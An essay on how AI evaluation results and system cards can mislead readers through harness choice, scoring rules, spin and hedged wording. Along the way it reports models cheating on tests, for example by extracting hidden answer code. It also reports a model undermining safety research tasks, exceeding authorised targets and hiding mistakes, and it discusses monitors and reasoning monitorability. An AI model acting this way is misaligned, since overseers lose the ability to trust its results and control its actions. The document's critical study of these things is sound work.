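The software around a model, called a harness, determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between steps. It can affect a test result as much as the choice of model. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. ARC-AGI-3 tests general capability, not danger, but the gap between the scores shows unusually clearly how much the set-up can affect a result.

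ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports Astra's scores with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and leaves the model to decide which notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9% with the second harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed, preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness, well above its best score with the standard one.

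Reporting the lower score isn't necessarily more honest. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense its conversations. ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the other setup measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

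Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. The most widely spread comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement, and admits that its own earlier coverage made the unequal comparison.

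OpenAI had a reason to want a high score on ARC-AGI-3, but on a dangerous-capability test, a weak harness makes the model look safer and may also save the developer work. An attacker would use the best tools available, so the most important result for judging the danger is the highest one a capable attacker could achieve.

Several reports published in or before 2025 probably understated what models could do. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, though METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the same model. On one set of cyber tests that Meta had run with very poor elicitation, other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities was still correct, but the low score was not good evidence for it.

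### Which runs count, and how to score them

Results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. A model that completes a task 20% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow several attempts. The higher figure is more relevant if the user can check the results and keep the best one, as a researcher often can. Success on a single attempt may be the better measure for a cyberattack that alerts the defenders if it fails.

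Evaluators also have to decide how to count refusals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes the difficulty outside testers had when the model's safeguards flagged an ordinary test question. Those using Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface got no answer, and could either count that as a failure or pass the question to Opus 4.8. In a danger test, counting refusals as failures would measure how well the safeguards work rather than how capable the model is if someone gets past them.

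METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon varied greatly depending on a single scoring rule, which determined how to treat attempts where the model cheated. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it using over 100 software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a flaw in the test environment or used a method that the task prohibited. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

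| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol an estimate of 11.3 hours. If METR had published only that figure, it would have been accurate under that rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places Sol, at 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Readers would have made the same comparison without knowing that the estimate could be more than 20 times higher under another rule.

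None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a shortcut as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it skipped. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. A model's ability to find and exploit a flaw in the test environment is also relevant to judging the risk of cyberattacks.

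METR published all three estimates and warned that none was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be correct, but OpenAI, which developed Sol, supplied those scores.

Readers also need something to compare a score with, usually human performance. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play its games before launch, and for each level it took the median number of actions among players who completed it. In the harness with OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's summary compares Astra with "the median tested human", but the median excludes everyone who failed to finish the level. Excluding them made little difference to the overall impression here, since it probably made the standard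 harder for Astra to beat.

In a test of biological knowledge, the choice of human comparison group can make a dangerous model look harmless. Suppose the model answers 60% of questions correctly, specialists answer 75% and biology undergraduates answer 30%. The model would seem limited in a report that compared it only with the specialists. But Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns help for people with a basic technical background, such as the undergraduates, and the model answers twice as many questions correctly as they do.

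### Results without an explanation

By 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all publishing dangerous-capability results. One critic who reviewed them that year argued that the companies mostly failed to explain why the results meant their models were safe. Some of the results seemed to suggest the models were unsafe.

OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its model o3. The model matched or beat human experts on three and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be useful. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not explain how it knew they couldn't already do so. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without any human scores for comparison.

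Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds for individual tests meant or which tests its decision depended on. It reported cyber results for Claude Opus 4 even more vaguely. For one group of three simulated networks, it said only that Opus 4 had generally done better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had passed two of the three.

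The critic objected less to DeepMind's cyber tests, because the scores were low enough to suggest that the model wasn't dangerous. But DeepMind did not say what score would have changed its mind, and without knowing this, a reader can't estimate the likelihood ratio.

I have found no point-by-point reply from the three companies.

Anthropic staff did answer a similar complaint, that a deceptive model might have produced the same results as those in the alignment section of the Claude 4 card. They said the section was never meant as a safety case. The argument for releasing Opus 4 was in a different section and rested on the model's limited capabilities and, for misuse, on its safeguards. One of them added that they had wanted to let readers see what the company was seeing and decide for themselves whether to be nervous.

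Later cards address some of the 2025 criticism. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns novel weapons. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic concludes that the model does not cross this threshold because it was too weak at open-ended thinking and at recovering from critical errors to replace most kinds of world-class expert. But Anthropic also reports that the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts, and calls the decision much less clear than for earlier models. Readers can dispute this reasoning, which they could hardly do with the bare statement about Sonnet 4.

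Developers have also begun to publish new kinds of result, such as how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that OpenAI was the first to include such a measure in a standard release, with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that it later reported a notable decline for Astra. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish such results, but Anthropic defines its measures differently, so readers can't easily compare the companies.

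### Simula's comparison of system cards

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a study by researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, of what system cards reveal and how they present it. The researchers compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed how open the documents were and how far an outsider could check them, but did not test the models.

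They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. OpenAI's and Google's cards had similar problems. Anthropic gave more information than either company about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. But it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

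Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic's card reported worsening safety results quietly, under a reassuring headline. The card includes the UK's AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test and evaluate it. The card also includes the declines Simula found in the model's resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and in its handling of conversations about self-harm.

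The card's executive summary only partly supports this criticism. It mentions regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. On prompt injection, it highlights the best result yet on one outside benchmark and describes the model's general resistance to attack as comparable to its predecessors'. It omits the institute's sevenfold finding. Anthropic said in its launch post that the level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to Opus 4.8's.

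Simula's summary is also incomplete, because it gives the sevenfold increase without the two rates. An increase from 0.1% to 0.7% and one from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold, but readers would react very differently to them.

Simula found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and concluded that the problem was industry-wide. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was more direct about at least one regression, saying that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

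### Documented selection and missing information

To show that a developer has selected its results, an outsider needs some evidence of what it left out. Simula had this evidence for the sevenfold finding, which was in the body of the card but not in the summary. Singh and colleagues had it for the number of Meta's variants, but not for their scores. Often an outsider can see only that information is missing. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the Astra system card had "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal test of how often the model makes things up, not even the number of questions. The missing details make the result hard to interpret, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI hid a worse one.

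Forlini's main finding, which is harder to classify, came from comparing archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra. Several scores had changed within hours. The rate at which Astra made things up went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The mathematics score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Other changes favoured Anthropic, whose models' scores rose on a medical test. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the performance available to users, and that most test scores vary by a few percentage points between runs.

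The archived copies prove that OpenAI had more than one figure for the same test, but not that it chose figures to make Astra look better. OpenAI does disclose one selection rule in a note in the launch post, that scores are "the maximum at any effort". Readers therefore know that this rule favors higher scores and can allow for it.

Companies sometimes release a model without publishing a safety report. Google did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, despite having promised to publish a report for every major new model (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google said that it had tested the model and that a report was coming. Companies' own policies don't always require publication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind had not committed in its safety framework to sharing evaluation results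 with the public, whereas OpenAI had promised to publish the information relevant to its decisions on major releases.

### Good reasons to leave results out

Some information is dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped plan a biological attack might help a reader carry one out. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and publishing test questions can spoil a test because later models may learn the answers in training. Companies that signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 promised to be open about their evaluations, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Even then, they promised to share the details with their home governments.

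These reasons usually justify leaving out a test's details, but not its outcome. The developer in the invented cyberattack passage could have published the scores from its later round without describing any of the attacks. Readers would have reached the right conclusion without learning anything that would help them break into a network.

If even the outcome is too sensitive to publish, the developer can say that it has withheld a result and whether that result makes the model look more or less dangerous. Readers have to take its word for this, but their overall impression can still be accurate. Withholding evidence does not affect the conclusion if it agrees with what the developer published. If the evidence contradicts the published findings and the developer does not adjust its conclusion, the report is misleading, even if the developer has a good reason for secrecy.

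Some developers let reviewers see information they withhold from the public. For its report on the alignment risk of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave an internal team access to the redacted text and planned to show it to some external reviewers. It planned to ask all of them whether the redactions were appropriate. METR thinks it reasonable for developers to check outside evaluators' reports for trade secrets, and said that OpenAI's review of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol had not changed the report's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

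The most ordinary reason to leave tests out of a report is length. Anthropic's staff said that much of what they learned about Claude 4 came from large numbers of improvised tests, which are harder to document than a few big standard ones. One of them estimated that a report that required much less trust from readers would have to be a few times longer than the original, which was about 120 pages. A developer in this position can still use a paragraph to state how many tests it ran, how many gave worrying results and how it chose the examples it included.

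## How emphasis and wording shape the impression

A report can mislead even when the developer has left nothing out. A worrying result may be on page 90 while the summary describes a better one, or a phrase such as "no evidence of" may suggest a more thorough search than anyone carried out. Medicine again has some of the best evidence, because researchers can compare a trial's results with how its authors described them.

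### Experiments on spin and paltering

Spin is wording or emphasis, intentional or not, that makes results look stronger than they are. According to *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, common forms include misleading titles, undue attention to secondary measures, and claims of benefit that the data don't support.

*Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers 93 reports of heart trials in which the treatment made no significant difference to the primary outcome. The reviewers found spin in the conclusions of 48% of the abstracts and 54% of the full articles. In 13 abstracts, the authors emphasized a favorable result on a secondary measure, and in ten they emphasized a favorable result in a subgroup of patients.

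Isabelle Boutron and colleagues tested in 2014 whether spin changes what doctors believe. They took 30 abstracts that contained spin, all from cancer trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, and rewrote each without it. They then randomly assigned each of 300 clinicians to read one version of one abstract. Those who read spin rated the treatment's benefit about 0.7 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The confidence interval ran from just above zero to about 1.4, so the effect was probably real but may have been small.

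People who mislead with true statements often don't feel they have been dishonest. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) examines paltering, the active use of truthful statements to create a misleading impression. In one experiment, 550 people recruited online imagined selling a used car. The car had failed to start twice in the past year, but the previous week it had started without trouble at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems.

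The researchers randomly divided the sellers into two groups. One group could tell the truth or lie by saying the car had never had problems. The other could tell the truth or palter, by replying that the car drove smoothly and had started in the cold the week before. Telling the truth gave a seller a 30% chance of earning a $1 bonus, paltering 60% and lying 80%.

Although the palter paid less than the lie, 71% of the sellers who could palter chose to mislead the buyer, compared with 55% of those who could lie. Sellers also rated the palter as more ethical, at an average of 4.05 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.12 for the lie. That difference of 1.39 standard deviations is very large for a psychology experiment. After the researchers adjusted for these ratings, the two groups no longer differed significantly in how often they misled buyers. People may therefore palter more readily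 because it feels less wrong. The experiment didn't measure how many buyers a palter would fool, because the researchers fixed the chances of a sale in advance.

Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course. Some 52% admitted to paltering in some or most of their negotiations, but only 21% admitted to lying that often. About a third considered their palters honest, while 5% thought the same of their lies. This survey needs more caution than the experiment. Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, has been accused of falsifying data in other research, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors said that she took part in collecting the data for the executive survey but not for any other study in the paper, and the fourth did not know.

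In later experiments in the same paper, the people who had been deceived were less forgiving. Once they discovered the deception, they judged a palter about as harshly as a lie, and they thought it was worse when it answered a direct question. A developer who checks a system card only for false sentences is using the palterer's standard, that each statement be true. Many readers open the card with a direct question, whether the model is safe, and will judge the card by what it led them to believe.

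### Two accurate headlines for one biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed the core of the procedure: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use both the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

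Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which the researchers had named as their primary outcome before the trial began. Because so few people finished, the researchers later fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that AI would make a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

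A journalist could truthfully write either of these headlines:

> Beginners with AI no more likely to finish virus lab work, trial finds

> AI makes beginners 1.4 times as likely to succeed at virus lab tasks, trial estimates

Someone who saw only the first would probably conclude that AI gave little or no help. But the trial was too small to support that, and one more success in the AI group would have made the two groups level. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of participants to finish without AI and 40.4% with it, and far fewer did. They calculated that even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. It would have found no effect about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI made no difference. The result is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if AI makes no difference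 as if it doubles the odds, so it should shift a reader's view only slightly toward no difference.

The second headline would lead readers to think that the researchers had measured a 40% increase in danger. The estimate is much less certain, because their model gives about a one-in-seven chance that AI makes no difference or hinders people, and they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The estimate also describes a typical task in an equipped laboratory, whereas somebody trying to make a virus would have to find the materials, set up the laboratory and complete every step.

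Both headlines also leave out the date. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, partly because the models and people's skill in using them keep changing. A reader in late 2026 who takes either headline to be about current models will overestimate how much it tells her.

The detailed results are more informative than either headline. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the four main tasks, it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Yet participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. These results suggest that AI gives some help with starting and following a procedure, but they leave open whether it helps enough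 for many more people to finish.

The researchers' abstract is more informative than either headline because it gives both main results and the interval for the estimate. However, its concluding sentence is a little too firm in stating that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". The interval for completing the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without AI, and the upper end of that range would be a substantial increase.

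Medical researchers would call the second headline spin, because it puts a later analysis ahead of the primary outcome. A drug company wants its trial to show an effect, so leading with the primary outcome protects patients from false hope. A developer testing its own model for danger would rather find no effect, and a small trial is more likely to find none. Requiring headlines to give the primary outcome would therefore do little to prevent false reassurance unless they also had to give the interval. A fair headline might be "Trial too small to tell whether 2025 AI helps beginners finish virus lab work".

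### What readers take from cautious phrases

In 1951, Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped run the CIA's Office of National Estimates, discovered how differently people read the same words. His office had written that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent took this to mean a chance of about 65%, but when he asked members of the Board of National Estimates, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Collins recounts the episode in *Words of estimative probability*, drawing on a Harvard Business Review article.

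The CIA later published survey results for dozens of such expressions. The most common reading of "serious possibility" was 60% among analysts and 70% among the policy officials who read their work, but only about half of each group came within ten points of their group's most common answer. Respondents agreed much more about "better than even chance", which both groups most often took to mean 60%. For that phrase, 78% of the analysts and 87% of the officials answered within ten points of that figure.

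Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* argues for using a few expressions of probability consistently. It opens with an officer briefing colleagues from an aerial photograph. The officer gives the length of a runway, calls the airfield "almost certainly" military, and adds that the other side could easily make it part of a network of strategic bases and that "it is possible that they will". The runway's length is a fact, and "almost certainly" at least conveys a high probability. But almost anything is possible, so listeners must guess how likely the other side is to add the airfield to such a network.

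Safety reports often say that testers found no evidence of a problem, but how reassuring this is depends on how likely they were to find the problem if it existed. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic wrote that it saw "no indication" that the model could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, and that it had "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. A reader might start at even odds that a serious jailbreak exists, then read a true statement that testers found no evidence of one. Her confidence that there isn't one should rise to 91% if the testers had a 90% chance of finding such a jailbreak, but only to 53% if they had a 10% chance.

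Two accurate descriptions of the same test results can leave readers with different impressions. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a cyberattack, its developer can truthfully write that it "found no evidence" that the model could complete the attack. The developer can also truthfully write that it "cannot rule out" a success rate of one in ten, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. The first statement would probably reassure readers, while the second sounds much more worrying.

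A developer may also be unable to rule out a danger because its tests have become too easy. If a model gets nearly everything right, the test can no longer distinguish a model just above the threshold from one far above it. So "cannot rule out" can mean a 2% chance of danger that the test was too small to exclude, or a strong suspicion that no test is hard enough to settle. The developer could prevent this confusion by stating roughly how likely it thinks the danger is and what result would have ruled it out.

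When a developer adds safeguards "as a precaution", readers tend to infer that the danger is unproven and that the developer is doing more than it has to. The phrase would still be true if the developer's staff thought the danger 70% likely, since people also take precautions against probable harms. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 uses similar but milder wording when it states that the company will "treat" the model as having the capabilities at its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known weapons. Readers learn from this how Anthropic acts, but they could reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic believes the model has those capabilities. The card is clearer about jailbreaks, where it gives the model's capabilities as the reason for a temporarily wider safety margin.

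A statement that a model has not reached a threshold reduces a matter of degree to a yes or no. Readers don't learn how far short the model fell, and the wording suggests a comfortable distance. Anthropic's card helps by explaining that Opus 5.5 stayed below the higher threshold, for novel weapons, because it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Claude Mythos 5.1 below it. The card adds that the two models differed only modestly. Comparisons like this with the previous model are accurate but can hide a trend. After eight successive 10% increases in capability, each of which a card could describe as modest, the latest model would be more than twice as capable as the original.

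Favorable wording can also mislead when a test measures dangerous capabilities. According to the card, Opus 5.5 "meets or exceeds" two earlier models on every cyber evaluation reported. Higher scores on these tests mean that the model is more capable, but also that it could do more damage in the wrong hands. The card also reports that the model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of any model tested, and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Both results may reflect a single tendency to comply. A summary that quoted only the first result would be accurate but would make that tendency look like an improvement.

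When a report calls a risk "very low", readers can easily assume that the evidence is strong. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low because the model couldn't easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this finding about the model's abilities relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, since the model had done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be useful. The survey may have reached the right answer, but a reader who sees "very low" in a technical document is likely to imagine measurements, and would be less confident in the conclusion if the survey were mentioned beside it.

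Words such as "low" also leave the size of a risk unclear. Many people would call both a one-in-a-hundred and a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe low, though the first is 10,000 times the second. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected a system card whose summary had "low" where the body had "very low". Without numbers, readers could not know how much the difference mattered. Some intelligence agencies have adopted fixed scales that tie such words to ranges of probability.

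### Claude "leads" 26% of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published two statements about AI's part in its research that both sound true but appear to conflict. On 17 September, it reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Five days later, it wrote in the system card for Opus 5.5 that its measurements had not shown a twofold speed-up in development that was both "sustained" and "AI-attributable".

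On its own, the first statement suggests that AI development is already escaping its human developers' control. Someone who read only the second might think that AI was making little difference. Both conclusions go beyond the evidence.

"Leads" is a level on the scale Anthropic used to rate its research tasks, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the model "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads": it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 had been below 1% in February. Anthropic rated none of the work it measured at AL5.

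A simple calculation shows how the two statements can both be true. Suppose that the percentages represent the time the work would have taken without AI, that Claude does its 26% *s* times as fast as people would, and that everything else takes as long as before. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.74 + 0.26/*s*)

If Claude works five times as fast, research as a whole goes about 1.26 times as fast. Even if Claude finished its share instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still need just as long for the other 74%.

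That leaves out the work on which Claude collaborates. More than 90% of the total was at AL3 or above, so about 64% was at AL3 itself. If Claude made the AL3 work 1.3 times as fast and the work it leads three times as fast, the overall speed-up would be about 1.5. If it made them twice and five times as fast, the overall speed-up would be about 2.1. The 26% figure is therefore compatible with a speed-up above or below two, and readers can't work out either of Anthropic's statements from the other.

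The link between Claude's share of the work and the speed of development is probably even weaker. Claude may do work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, which would raise its share without speeding up the next model. Researchers may also have to wait for computing power or long training runs, however quickly Claude writes the code.

Each of several qualifications in the system card's statement lets it stay true in circumstances that many readers would find remarkable. A 1.8-fold speed-up would not be twofold, and a doubling that lasted a few weeks would not be sustained. If AI and extra computing power had together doubled the pace of development, the doubling would not be attributable to AI alone. The statement also includes no estimate of the actual speed-up. Even a rough estimate with a wide range would have stopped readers from taking "less than twofold" to mean "hardly any".

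The card also says that external testing produced findings "consistent with" its assessment. This claim is weak because the same findings may also be consistent with the opposite conclusion. METR (2026), whose summary appears in the card, examined whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, or would do so once staff used Opus 5.5. METR called its evaluation preliminary, had ten business days of access to test the model on five tasks, and said the work was not meant to check compliance with any particular threshold. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text. A reader who takes "consistent with" to mean that METR confirmed the company's assessment would misunderstand what METR set out to do.

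Small differences in wording changed the impression that news reports gave of the 26% figure. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, kept Anthropic's verb in quotation marks, which warns readers that it may have a special meaning. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, changed the verb to "drives" and called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figure measures who does the work, so it is only indirect evidence about speed. Boston 25 News used a milder headline, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* stated that Anthropic was not claiming that Claude could build its successor independently.

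Two of the articles also didn't make clear that the other percentage, about 90%, includes the 26% that Claude leads. Ghaffary wrote that Claude "also collaborates" with staff on about 90% of their work, and Boston 25 News similarly reported that about 90% was done in collaboration. Readers who took the two figures as separate shares would get a total of more than 100%.

The choice between a percentage and a count can have a similar effect. Anthropic also reported on the software monitor that checks its AI agents' actions before they take effect. In August, the monitor blocked 0.002% of the agents' more than one billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. That rate sounds negligible, but it amounts to more than 20,000 blocked decisions in one month, which sounds alarming. Neither figure measures how many of those decisions would have done harm, or how many harmful ones the monitor let through.

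### Repetition that looks like confirmation

The five news reports on the 26% figure all relied on the same blog post. They are good evidence that Anthropic published the figure, but they add nothing to Anthropic's own evidence that it is correct. Business Today reported that Anthropic acknowledged some reasons for doubt, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Someone who sees the figure five times in two days may still become more confident in it than someone who read the original post once.

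Bayes' rule shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose that a report has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a claim. A reader who starts at even odds should be 75% confident after one such report. Five independent reports would have a combined likelihood ratio of

$3^5 = 243$

and would leave her more than 99% confident. But if four of the reports merely repeat the first, the ratio for all five is still 3, and she should still be 75% confident.

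Readers often don't know whether reports are independent, and even a small suspicion of copying makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose five reports support a claim, and each independent report had a 0.6 probability of doing so if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the reports are all independent, their agreement is 243 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That ratio drops to about 36 if the reader thinks there is a 1% chance that all five came from one source, about 6.4 at 10%, and about 3.4 at 50%, which is barely more than the ratio of 3 for a single report. It drops so quickly because five independent reports would rarely all support a false claim, whereas five copies always agree.

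System cards and risk reports repeat findings for good reasons. A long document needs a summary, and a card can reasonably refer to an assessment the company has already published. The Opus 5.5 card does this when it gives the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". METR's summary likewise appears both in the card and on METR's website. Readers who see both copies might think that two organisations reached the conclusion separately, or that METR wrote about the model twice. METR prevents this with a note at the top explaining where the text came from.

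Repetition can make thin evidence look plentiful. In the months before the invasion of Iraq, it had this effect in the President's Daily Brief, a short intelligence summary read by American officials. An AI developer can avoid the problem by saying where a finding came from each time it appears, for example "in the August test described above" or "according to the same 16 staff". Readers can then tell repeated mentions of one test from separate tests.

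### Anecdotes and loaded words in research on scheming

Emphasis and wording can also make a model seem more dangerous than the evidence supports. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) made this criticism of research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The researchers worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous behaviour, so they had no obvious reason to play down the danger.

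Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. Summerfield and colleagues urged scheming researchers to avoid the same mistakes.

In a famous anecdote from that period, the chimpanzee Washoe, who had learned some sign language, saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Her trainers thought she might have invented a name for an animal she had no sign for, but she might have just noticed some water and then a bird. One exchange could not settle the matter. The trainers would have needed to know how often she put signs together in ways that meant nothing, and people are less likely to retell those occasions.

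To interpret a case in which an AI model hides a mistake, like some of the six that OpenAI published, researchers need to know the total number of runs and whether the model hides mistakes more often when it has something to gain. If it hides them 5% of the time either way, a hidden goal is a poor explanation, and carelessness in reporting may be a better one.

The choice of verb can lead readers to decide what a model knew before they see the evidence. "The model cheated" and "the model read a file that contained the answer" can both truthfully describe the same test run, but the first suggests that the model knew it was breaking a rule. METR reduced this problem in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by stating exactly what it counted as cheating, so that readers who disliked the word could judge the behaviour. Bland wording can also mislead. If a model had written in its reasoning that the rules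 forbade opening the file, and had then opened it, a report that mentioned only the opening would leave out the most important fact, which is that the model knew it was breaking the rules.

Researchers who study scheming have a good answer to part of the criticism. One case is enough to prove that something *can* happen. A model that has completed a cyberattack once is able to do so, even if it failed a hundred other times. Rare behaviour can also matter when companies run models at a very large scale, since an event that happens once in 10,000 runs would happen about 100 times in a million. But a single case is much weaker evidence about how often a model misbehaves, and even weaker evidence about why.

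In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised target in 48% of attempts on a new test designed to measure how often this happens. A measured rate largely answers the objection about anecdotes. It does less to answer the objection about human traits, because a model could exceed its target in pursuit of a hidden goal, or because its training had rewarded finishing the task by any route that worked. Those two explanations call for different safeguards, and a reader who sees only the word "scheming" beside the 48% is likely to assume the first.

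## One-sided argument in safety cases

A safety case has to argue for its conclusion, so outsiders can check its reasoning more easily than a system card's. But the author also chooses which arguments to include, and can mislead readers by leaving out the best reasons to doubt the conclusion.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three components from which engineers often build a safety case. Claims are statements about the system, its users or its surroundings. Evidence is the data behind a claim, such as test scores. Arguments link evidence to claims, or link several smaller claims to a larger one. Together they form a tree, and the claim at the top is usually that the system is safe enough, which for Buhl and colleagues means that it does not pose unacceptable risk.

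Here is a small invented case for a new AI model. The top claim is that releasing the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of serious cyberattacks. The argument is that a model unable to help with such attacks poses no unacceptable risk of them, and that six smaller claims together show that this model is unable to help:

1. The developer has identified the kinds of attack that could do serious harm (evidence: a review by security experts).
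2. The tests are no harder than real attacks of those kinds (evidence: a comparison with past incidents).
3. The testers brought out the model's full ability (evidence: records of the prompts, tools and attempts).
4. The model failed the tests (evidence: the scores).
5. The released model is no more capable than the version the testers used (evidence: the training records).
6. Users will not be able to make it much more capable later (evidence: trials with extra tools and training).

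Only the fourth claim is a test result. A system card might give the score and leave readers to assume the other five.

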